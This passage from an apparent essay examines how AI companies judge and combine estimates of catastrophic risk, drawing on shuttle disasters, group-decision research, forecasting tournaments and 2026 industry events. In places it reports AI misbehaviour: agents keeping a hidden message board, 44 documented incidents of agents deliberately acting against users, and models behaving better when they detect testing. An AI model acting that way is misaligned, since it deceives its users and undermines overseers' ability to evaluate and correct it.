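Some causes are hard to find even with good records, because no single decision looks bad. In normalisation of deviance, people gradually accept a known departure from safe practice because nothing bad has happened yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

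Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past rubber seals that should have contained it. Engineers had been finding damaged seals since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Each time, they studied the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable and recommended flying again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their reasoning, and they came to regard more damage as normal. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules, which let them approve the risk one small step at a time. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had broken the rules and knowingly risked lives.

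The night before the launch, the forecast was for very cold weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Managers at NASA challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private and reversed the advice. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had never heard about the argument.

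It also found that the people discussing temperature that night had compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights made the pattern obvious, because seals had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F (18°C) but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. The engineers were right, and the data that would have made their case much stronger was already available.

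NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home 16 days later, again killing seven people. The design requirements did not allow foam to come off and strike the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. Managers had come to see foam loss as a maintenance problem.

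While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing. Managers turned down or cancelled the requests, partly because they had not come through the official channel and nobody could point to a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was dangerous, but managers wanted evidence of danger before they would ask for pictures. The accident investigation board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email strongly protesting the decision but never sent it. He later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

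OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires staff to show that a situation is safe, which is where the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the burden of proof belonged. The rule might also help prevent staff from coming to see warning signs as normal, but only if they don't get used to declaring alarms false.

OpenAI staff who had already seen the message board could easily have normalised it as a quirk of the models. By 27 June it had existed for more than six weeks and, as far as anyone at the company knew, had done no harm. Normalisation is only a guess, though, because OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning. They may instead have been busy, or afraid of delaying a release. The remedy depends on the reason. Someone from outside the team may see at once what its members have stopped noticing, but won't help much if everyone can see the danger and nobody wants to cause a delay.

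### Whether people speak up

Rocha never sent his email, so his warning stopped at the first handover. Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard, has spent much of her career studying why people keep quiet at this point. Her main concept is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior.

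For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Trained investigators collected data on errors over six months, a survey measured how well each unit worked as a team, and a research assistant who knew neither set of results observed and interviewed the staff. Edmondson expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and relationships had higher rates of recorded errors. The rates varied about tenfold between units.

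The assistant observed that nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in others feared punishment and hid them. The assistant's impression of how open each unit was closely matched the unit's recorded error rate. So the better teams probably reported a larger share of their errors, and may not have made more. But the study covered only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them.

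Edmondson tested the idea more directly in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members answered seven questions about psychological safety, including whether the team held mistakes against people. Managers and others who received a team's work rated its performance separately. Teams that felt safer did more to learn, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors, and those that did more to learn performed better. The study measured everything at about the same time, so success may have made people feel safe. Factory teams can also usually see whether their work was good, which AI safety staff often can't.

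OpenAI may have made speaking up harder in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. They called this a pretext and believed the company was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company gave no details of what was wrong with the communications it objected to.

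Outsiders can't tell who is right. But colleagues decide whether to speak up based on what they believe happened, and when a dismissal isn't explained, they have to guess the reason. The three researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid. A company with real secrets to protect and good grounds for dismissing someone can still miss warnings if its staff don't know what they are allowed to say.

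Some OpenAI staff had spoken up before this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had been taking security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. People who speak up for years and see little change may well stop, even if nobody would punish them for continuing.

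### Counting incidents

Edmondson's hospital study implies that comparing AI companies by their number of recorded incidents can make the safer company look worse. Suppose company A has 100 incidents a year and its staff report 20% of them, while company B has 40 and its staff report 80%. The records will show 20 incidents at A and 32 at B. If a regulator or a board then punishes B for its high count, B's staff will learn to report less.

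METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on information from four companies, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. That total is good evidence that such behaviour happens, but it would be a poor basis for ranking the four companies, because one that looked harder or kept better records would have had more incidents to share. Similarly, the dozen or so incidents now publicly linked to OpenAI may reflect worse models and security, as some critics think, but they may also reflect more searching by outsiders and by the company itself.

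Even within one company, a change in the number of reports is hard to interpret. A rise may be good news if the company has just introduced a monitoring system or promised not to punish people who report. A rise with no such change is more worrying, and so is a sudden fall after someone is dismissed.

Other measures are harder to distort by staying quiet. One is the time between the first person noticing a problem and someone with authority deciding what to do. In the Hugging Face case, about eight weeks passed between the late-May sighting and the halt to the tests. Companies could also review near misses and record which handover of the warning failed.

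The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake could also help estimate how many incidents an AI company misses. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Similarly, if outside researchers find ten incidents by their own means and the company had already logged four of them, the company is probably detecting around 40% of incidents of that kind. If it has logged 20 in total, the true number is probably nearer 50. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every incident is equally easy to find. Outsiders mostly see what reaches the public internet, so they would miss incidents that stay inside a company's own network. An assessor with access to internal logs could check a random sample of them for incidents that the company's staff had missed.

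## Turning many judgements into one estimate of risk

A warning that reaches the executives seldom settles the matter. Ten people can read the same test results and form ten different views of how dangerous a model is. The company still has to make one decision, and the way it combines their views can change what it decides.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gets a yes-or-no question right. His jury theorem assumes that all voters have the same chance, above one half, of being right and that their errors are independent. Under those conditions a larger group does better than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost never wrong. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three people is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 98%.

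The weak point in combining judgements is the assumption that they are independent. People who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a large group can then do no better than its evidence allows.

Suppose a release committee relies on one set of tests, and the tests are misleading in one case out of five, perhaps because the model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. Each member is right 70% of the time when the tests are sound and 20% of the time when they are misleading, or 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the members' errors were independent, a majority of 101 members would be right about 98% of the time. But because they all rely on the same tests, the majority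 is almost always right when the tests are sound and almost always wrong when they are misleading, so it is right only about 80% of the time, and adding members will not help. A large majority is also little reassurance, since about 70% of the members agree when the majority is right and about 80% agree when it is wrong.

Error correlation is the degree to which people's mistakes lean the same way, so that adding people adds little information. For numerical estimates, such as the probability of an accident, a standard formula shows how much it costs. If *n* people are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the average of their estimates is as good as the average from this many independent people:

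effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which correlation multiplies by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.3, ten people are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and a hundred to about 3.3. No group, however large, is equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Ten people with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3, so a company would gain more from a few advisers who think differently than from ninety more who think alike.

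Nobody has published a figure for ρ inside a frontier AI company, but there is some evidence from Google. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) studied bets that employees placed on the company's projects and found that people who sat within a few feet of each other placed very similar bets. Hiring people who already agree presumably also raises the correlation.

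Adding people who know less can also make a group's judgement worse. If an expert who is right 80% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 74% of the time, even if their errors are independent. This is a good reason to leave a decision to the expert when a company can tell who that is. Companies mostly can't tell who the expert is on catastrophic risk, because nobody has a record of being right about it.

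### When a committee contradicts itself

Another problem with voting arises even if every member reasons perfectly. Suppose three people must decide whether to release a model, and all agree that release is safe only if the tests are valid and the safeguards hold.

| Member | Are the tests valid? | Do the safeguards hold? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
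| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts that the tests are valid and that the safeguards hold, but rejects the claim that both are true. This puzzle is known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it must work for any consistent set of individual opinions, treat the members equally and treat every proposition in the same way.

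A committee can avoid this contradiction by voting on the parts and deducing the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. In this example, the committee releases the model under the first procedure and holds it back under the second, so a chair who controls the agenda may control the result. The gap between the two procedures widens as the argument for safety gets longer. If the argument depends on ten claims and each of ten members doubts a different one, every claim passes nine to one even though no member believes the whole argument.

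Voting on the parts gives the company reasons it can check later and lets people concentrate on the parts they understand. But a wrong release may do far more damage than a wrong delay, which favours asking about the conclusion too. A company that has its evaluation team approve the tests and its security team approve the safeguards is already voting on the parts, perhaps without noticing. It could at least ask everyone involved whether they believe the whole argument and, if most don't, find out why before going ahead.

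### Facts that nobody mentions

A committee can also go wrong because its members don't tell each other what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three imaginary candidates. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. In some groups every student read all the facts, but in the others the experimenters divided them so that each student saw only two of A's good points and all four of A's bad ones. The four students still had all the facts between them, and the experimenters had told them that other members might know things they didn't.

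Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. Discussion didn't correct the false impression in the groups whose facts were arranged to favour B, where support for B rose from 61% beforehand to 75% afterwards. The students remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, but they had all known most of those points before it.

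Part of the explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four members has a 76% chance of being mentioned, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided than when everyone had all of it. Groups that pooled more of their members' private information made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56, which Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) class as a large effect in *‘I’ve Just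 Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. Groups of language models make many of the same mistakes (*Consilience*, 2026), so a committee of AI advisers would not automatically avoid them.

Making people care about the result may not be enough to get them to share what they know. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups mostly still chose the worse option when the experimenters gave them common goals and paid them for doing well. Even if everyone shares everything, the group may not find the best option. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people their own facts and then a written discussion that contained everyone else's. The participants still hardly ever found the best answer, because they judged new facts by whether they fitted their first preference.

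Groups can make better decisions if they exchange facts before saying which option they prefer. In an experiment described by Nicholson and colleagues, 40% of groups that did this found the best answer, compared with 7% of groups that stated their preferences first. Disagreement also helps. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three made a hiring decision. Groups almost never chose the best candidate when all their members began with the same wrong favourite. They did significantly better when members began with different favourites, even if all of them were wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

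Appointing someone to disagree is a weaker substitute. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, playing devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal friction. In another, members who each had to argue for a different candidate brought out more private facts but decided no better. Nicholson and colleagues themselves had groups imagine that their choice had already gone badly wrong and explain why, which improved both information sharing and the decision.

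Most of these experiments used people with no special knowledge and no history of working together, and the experimenters arranged the facts to mislead them. Nobody knows how often the facts in real decisions are arranged like this. OpenAI's decision to restart its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 looks like an example, since some staff knew about the agents' message board and those handling the incident did not. But if nobody at the meeting knew about the message board, running the meeting differently would not have brought it to light. The organisers of such a meeting need to ask beforehand who has seen the system behave oddly.

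### Groupthink

When a group of intelligent people makes a terrible decision, commentators often blame groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1971, using cases such as the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Janis thought that close-knit groups under stress suppress doubts to preserve agreement, which produces a recognisable set of symptoms and then a bad decision.

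The theory of groupthink has done poorly in tests. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little or no support for the central claim that close-knit groups are more prone to groupthink. In one of the studies, members of the less close-knit groups censored themselves more. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes an experiment from 2000 that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven of the others came out significantly in the opposite direction.

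The part of the theory about directive leaders has held up better. Esser found fairly consistent evidence that groups with such leaders do worse. They use fewer of the available facts and consider fewer solutions, and if the leader announces a favourite early, they tend to adopt it. Esser also found some evidence that methodical procedures help. Esser is more sympathetic to the theory than Aldag is, and notes that the experiments may not have created groups whose members felt they belonged together.

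The evidence gives a company more reason to worry about a chief executive who opens the meeting by saying that the model looks ready than about a safety team that is too friendly, which is what the theory of groupthink might lead it to worry about. The company can easily have the chief executive speak last instead.

### Estimating alone and then together

Discussion spreads mistakes as well as information, so one compromise is for people to write down their own estimates before they talk. This preserves whatever independence they have and reveals disagreements that would stay hidden in a polite meeting. Private estimates help to cancel people's individual errors, but they can't supply facts that each person lacks. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment wrote down their preferences privately before the discussion, and averaging those would also have produced the wrong president.

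The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to combine the benefits of both. Experts send in anonymous estimates, usually with reasons. A coordinator sends them all a summary, and they revise their figures over two or more rounds. Because the estimates are anonymous, people can change their minds without embarrassment and can't just follow the most senior person. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies of the method's accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Compared with a plain average of separate estimates, it was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Many of those studies used students answering factual questions. Agreement after several rounds may also partly mean that people have drifted towards the middle.

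The best evidence on group forecasting comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. A team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, the Good Judgment Project, won it. Thousands of volunteers assigned probabilities to political and economic events, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Each score was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so confident errors received the worst scores.

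The organisers assigned volunteers at random to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training and teamwork each improved accuracy. Less than an hour of training reduced errors by 6% to 11% in each year of the tournament. The organisers also put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into their own teams, which did even better. Teams in the tournament had weeks to work on a question, discussed it in writing and learned how accurate they had been, which may explain why they succeeded where the student groups failed.

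The project also adjusted its averages, and the adjustment shows why correlation matters so much. Suppose two people start from even odds, study separate evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their combined evidence supports about 84%, so a plain average is too low. If they had read the same memo, the right answer would still be 70%. The same calculation would combine two 5% estimates of a danger into 0.3%. A company that mistook shared evidence for separate evidence could therefore dismiss a real risk.

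### Betting inside companies

A prediction market lets people bet on an event, and the price serves as a running estimate of its probability. Unlike a meeting, a market inside a company lets an employee profit from bad news without having to tell the boss.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) examined prediction markets at Google, Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries. Market prices were more accurate than the experts' forecasts at all three. The largest improvement was at Ford, where the market's forecasts of weekly sales had a squared error 25% lower than the official expert's, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Google's markets were too optimistic about the company's projects, and people working on a project and their friends tended to bet on its success. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic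 and made more from their bets. Google's bias faded as experienced traders bet against it.

Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive, and trading in its internal prediction market put very poor odds on the next attempt. Managers hadn't heard this from their staff. A senior manager joked to the whole company about the lack of "brown-nosing", changed the plan for the job and filled it that quarter.

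Successes like this did not make the market part of how Google was run, and it closed in 2011. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Dan Schwarz, an engineer who launched a second market in 2020, explains why such projects struggle. He recalls that most of the managers who forecast demand for data centres accepted that a market would be more accurate, but their own bosses did not reward accuracy. A vice-president at Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, agreed that Schwarz's forecasts would help different divisions understand each other, but objected that the division wanted to restrict that information. In 2022 Schwarz ran a forecasting contest on language models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, Google's management was much more surprised than the employees closest to the company's own models.

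A frontier AI company would have further difficulties with prediction markets. Google kept some secret projects off its market, and an AI company's most dangerous work is among its most secret, so only a few people could bet on it. Anyone who had bet on an accident would profit if it happened, and nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end. A company could still run markets on questions that will be settled sooner, such as whether outside testers will get past a new safeguard within a month.

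### Sixty quiet releases

Forecasters improve when they learn quickly and often whether they were right. Catastrophes are too rare to provide that feedback, and nobody would survive the worst ones to check the forecasts.

Suppose a company has released 60 models without a disaster. If each release had a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of getting through all 60 would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record therefore rules out only risks above about 4.9% per release. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer with less calculation. After *n* trials without an event, the upper limit on the risk is roughly 3/n, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

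This is a ceiling, and the true risk may be far lower. But lowering the ceiling to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe releases, and no company will have that many. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that every release is equally risky. A company's next model is usually more capable than its earlier ones, so sixty safe releases of weaker models provide little evidence about its risk.

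Scoring people fails for the same reason. One adviser might say that each of 100 experiments has a 1% chance of a serious accident, and another might say 0.1%. If the first is right, there is still a 37% chance that no accident happens, in which case the second adviser will look better and the company will learn to trust the wrong person.

Near misses help in estimating risk because they are more common than disasters. But turning them into a probability of disaster requires a theory of how one leads to the other, and the experts disagree about that theory.

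### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, split almost evenly between the two groups. The tournament rewarded accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made estimates alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning.

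Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

Each group had reasons to distrust the other. Specialists know more about the technology, but people who fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers. Superforecasters have a proven record on questions that resolve within a year or so. Their habit of expecting things to stay roughly the same works well on such questions, but could be disastrous when they estimate catastrophic AI risk.

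A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change people's minds. It recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views most. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. Neither group's views changed much during the project.

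The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, including harms short of extinction. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm and how fast society would adapt.

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Those results could help show which group deserved more trust. In September 2025, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. People who did well on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about long-term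 risks.

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that by 2025 an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. This counts somewhat in favour of the specialists, who were less wrong, and against low estimates of the danger that assumed slow progress, but it doesn't settle how dangerous fast progress is.

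A company whose advisers are this divided can get very different estimates by choosing how to combine their answers. If half say 20% and half say 0.12%, the ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 1.5%. If one side has one more adviser than the other, the median is that side's estimate. A company that has promised to stop at 5% would have to stop if it used the ordinary average, but not if it used the geometric mean.

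The ordinary average is the right one for a decision-maker who thinks each side is equally likely to be correct, because a 50% chance that the risk is 20% makes the overall risk at least 10%. The company should choose a formula before anyone sees the estimates, and should show executives the two clusters as well as the result, because someone who reads only "1.5%" will not learn that half of the advisers think the risk is more than ten times greater.

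## How hiring, pay and competition bend judgement

A company chooses the advisers whose estimates it combines, and it pays many of them partly in shares. Its rivals are ready to take its customers if it slows down. All three can bias its judgement of the danger, even if everyone who works there is honest.

### Kovařík's argument

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Vojta Kovařík argues that an AI company could accept a risk of human extinction that nearly all of its employees would refuse. He reasons that, in purely financial terms, going bankrupt is as bad for a company as destroying the world, because the company loses everything either way.

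Kovařík imagines a company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company is worth $1 trillion and its value is proportional to its market share, the gamble costs it $100 billion on average (0.10 × $1 trillion), while the cautious option costs $200 billion. A company that cared only about money would gamble at any risk below 20%.

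The calculation is different for most of the company's owners. An investor with 2% of their savings in the company would lose 0.4% of those savings under the cautious option. The gamble carries a 10% chance of losing everything, so their average loss would be 10% of their savings, 25 times as much. A typical investor who understood the choice would therefore prefer the cautious option even for selfish financial reasons. Founders and employees, who may have most of their wealth in the company, have much less financial reason to prefer it.

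Kovařík then has to explain why decent employees would go along with the gamble. High pay is one explanation, but Kovařík looks for mechanisms that work even on people who wouldn't do it for money, such as selective hiring. If people disagree about the size of a risk, a company can end up with staff who sincerely think it is small, or who are too shy to object.

Employees also face a collective-action problem, in which individually sensible choices produce a result nobody wants. If a company replaces anyone who won't work on a dangerous project, an engineer who refuses loses the job and the project goes ahead anyway. A hundred engineers who refused together might stop it, but each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Kovařík still recommends refusing, because the company has to wait for a replacement, who will probably be less skilled.

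Information can also get split up, as in the hidden-profile experiments, if teams that rarely talk each know only part of what would reveal a danger. If budgets and promotions go to whoever helps the business, a safety team may be unable to do much. Nobody has to plan any of this, because competition favours companies whose habits happen to help profits.

Kovařík presents these mechanisms as possibilities, and doesn't know which matter most or whether their overall effect is bad. An OpenAI employee who replied thought selective hiring was very real, since people who worry about extinction often refuse to join the company or leave because of stress. The employee doubted that secrecy between teams made much difference, and thought people almost never lost their jobs for caring about extinction. The employee wrote this before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Senior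 staff often seemed to want a great achievement or a part in shaping the future more than money. But alignment work got much more support if it improved the models or prevented an embarrassing failure in a current product.

The same employee guessed that most people at OpenAI did not take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. If that was true, the company had little need to override its employees' fears, because most people with those fears had either not been hired or had already resigned.

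Another reader objected that many employees think the risk is worth taking because less responsible rivals would otherwise gain power, which is much the same reason Anthropic gives for not stopping alone. There is some evidence that rivals do step in. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that when Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, the Defense Department cut its use of them, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later. But staff at several competing companies believe that theirs is the responsible one, and at least some of them must be wrong.

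Kovařík also concedes that the argument is hard to test. If a study found no bias in a company's hiring, a critic could always reply that the bias is more indirect. Researchers who study discrimination have the same difficulty.

### A worked example of selection

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1,000 researchers make honest estimates of that chance. Their estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so the average is 10%, which is correct. If only those who put the risk below 5% are willing to work on the project, the company can recruit from 250 researchers, whose average estimate is 2.5%.

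The company's average risk estimate is a quarter of the field's, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. Hiring more people from the same 250 won't correct this gap. If the chief executive polls the staff, they will all put the risk under 5%, and their agreement will look like strong evidence.

Real selection is less strict. Suppose the chance that someone joins falls steadily as their estimate of the risk rises, reaching zero at 20%. The average estimate among staff is then 6.7%. This error is smaller but harder to notice, because the company still employs some people who are very worried.

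A company could check for this error by asking people who resigned or turned down its job offers for their estimates. Those estimates would probably be biased in the other direction, but a large gap between them and the staff's estimates would show that a poll of employees is a poor guide to what informed people think.

### Shares, status and rivalry

People's beliefs can also shift after they join. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. People who do this usually feel they are being fair.

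In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly to find out whether they lacked a useful enzyme. The paper was ordinary and never changed colour. Students who had been told that this was a bad sign took longer to accept the result than those who had been told it was a good one, and they were more likely to repeat the test. Staff at an AI company can do the same when they test their models. If they repeat only the tests with alarming results, some real dangers will disappear from the record because the repeat missed them by chance.

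Taking a side also affects judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of participants read the file of a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to negotiate a settlement. 28% of pairs failed to agree when they learned which side they were on before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Those who knew their side first also made more one-sided predictions of what a judge would award, even though accurate predictions earned them money. Staff at an AI company are in a similar position to those participants, because they always know which side they are on before they read the test results.

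Rivalry may add to this by giving people a position to defend. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign sides. Debaters' beliefs about the facts moved towards the side they were assigned. An executive who repeatedly tells customers and governments that the company is more careful than its competitors may come to believe it.

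Admitting to a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they were paid more if the estimate was accurate, and about $20 when they were paid more if it was too high. When they also had to disclose this incentive, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt that the warning made it fair to exaggerate. The people they advised allowed for some of the bias, but not enough.

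Most of these experiments used students and small sums of money, and nobody has repeated them with AI researchers whose shares are worth millions. People may not try harder to be accurate even when their own lives are at stake, because one engineer's accurate belief hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe, while a comforting belief makes every working day easier.

### Anthropic's share listing

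Anthropic's shares, priced at $83, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that they opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year. Anthropic plans to start its next pretraining run in January, when many of the people involved will still own shares they can't sell.

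Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares and a delay would lower the price by 10%, costing them $500,000. The delay would also reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. If the employee values their own life at $10 million, a round figure close to those American regulators use, this extra safety is worth $10,000 to them (0.001 × $10 million). The delay therefore costs them 50 times what they gain. The extra safety is worth $80 trillion if the lives of all 8 billion people are valued in the same way.

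Few employees would reason so selfishly, and some have promised much of their stock to charity. But those who hope to save lives by donating shares also have a reason to want the price to rise.

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed a safety delay in the prospectus for its public share sale. The company had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect the model's weights against theft, and it warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The warning is credible because customers move quickly to new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

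An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus described the returns on safety spending as unclear, and said safety competed for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, add that safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July. The rest went to other research, at a company that had told investors its technology could threaten humanity's existence. The small share doesn't prove neglect, since some safety work needs little computing power.

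The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic presented what seems to be the same delay in two ways. In October the company described it to investors as a financial risk, and in late November, after the listing, Amodei described it to the public as responsible leadership. Both descriptions can be true, and the law requires a company to tell investors what might hurt them. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule. Investors evidently did not see the six-week delay as a disaster, since the shares rose by about 7% on the morning it made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

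Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The second conclusion was too pessimistic, since Anthropic later announced a delay of its own. Mowshowitz also noticed Kovařík's point in the market for the company's debt, since bondholders would do no better than shareholders if Anthropic killed everyone.

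On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He argued that the money put it in a stronger position to do this. That is plausible in the short term. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing raised more, and had $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months. A six-week delay doesn't threaten its survival. But its commitments totalled about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, and it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing, so a pause of a year or more would be much harder to afford.

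The law requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these duties might conflict with financial performance. This requirement gives directors legal room to choose safety, but they still have to recognise when that choice is necessary.

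### Dissent in autumn 2026

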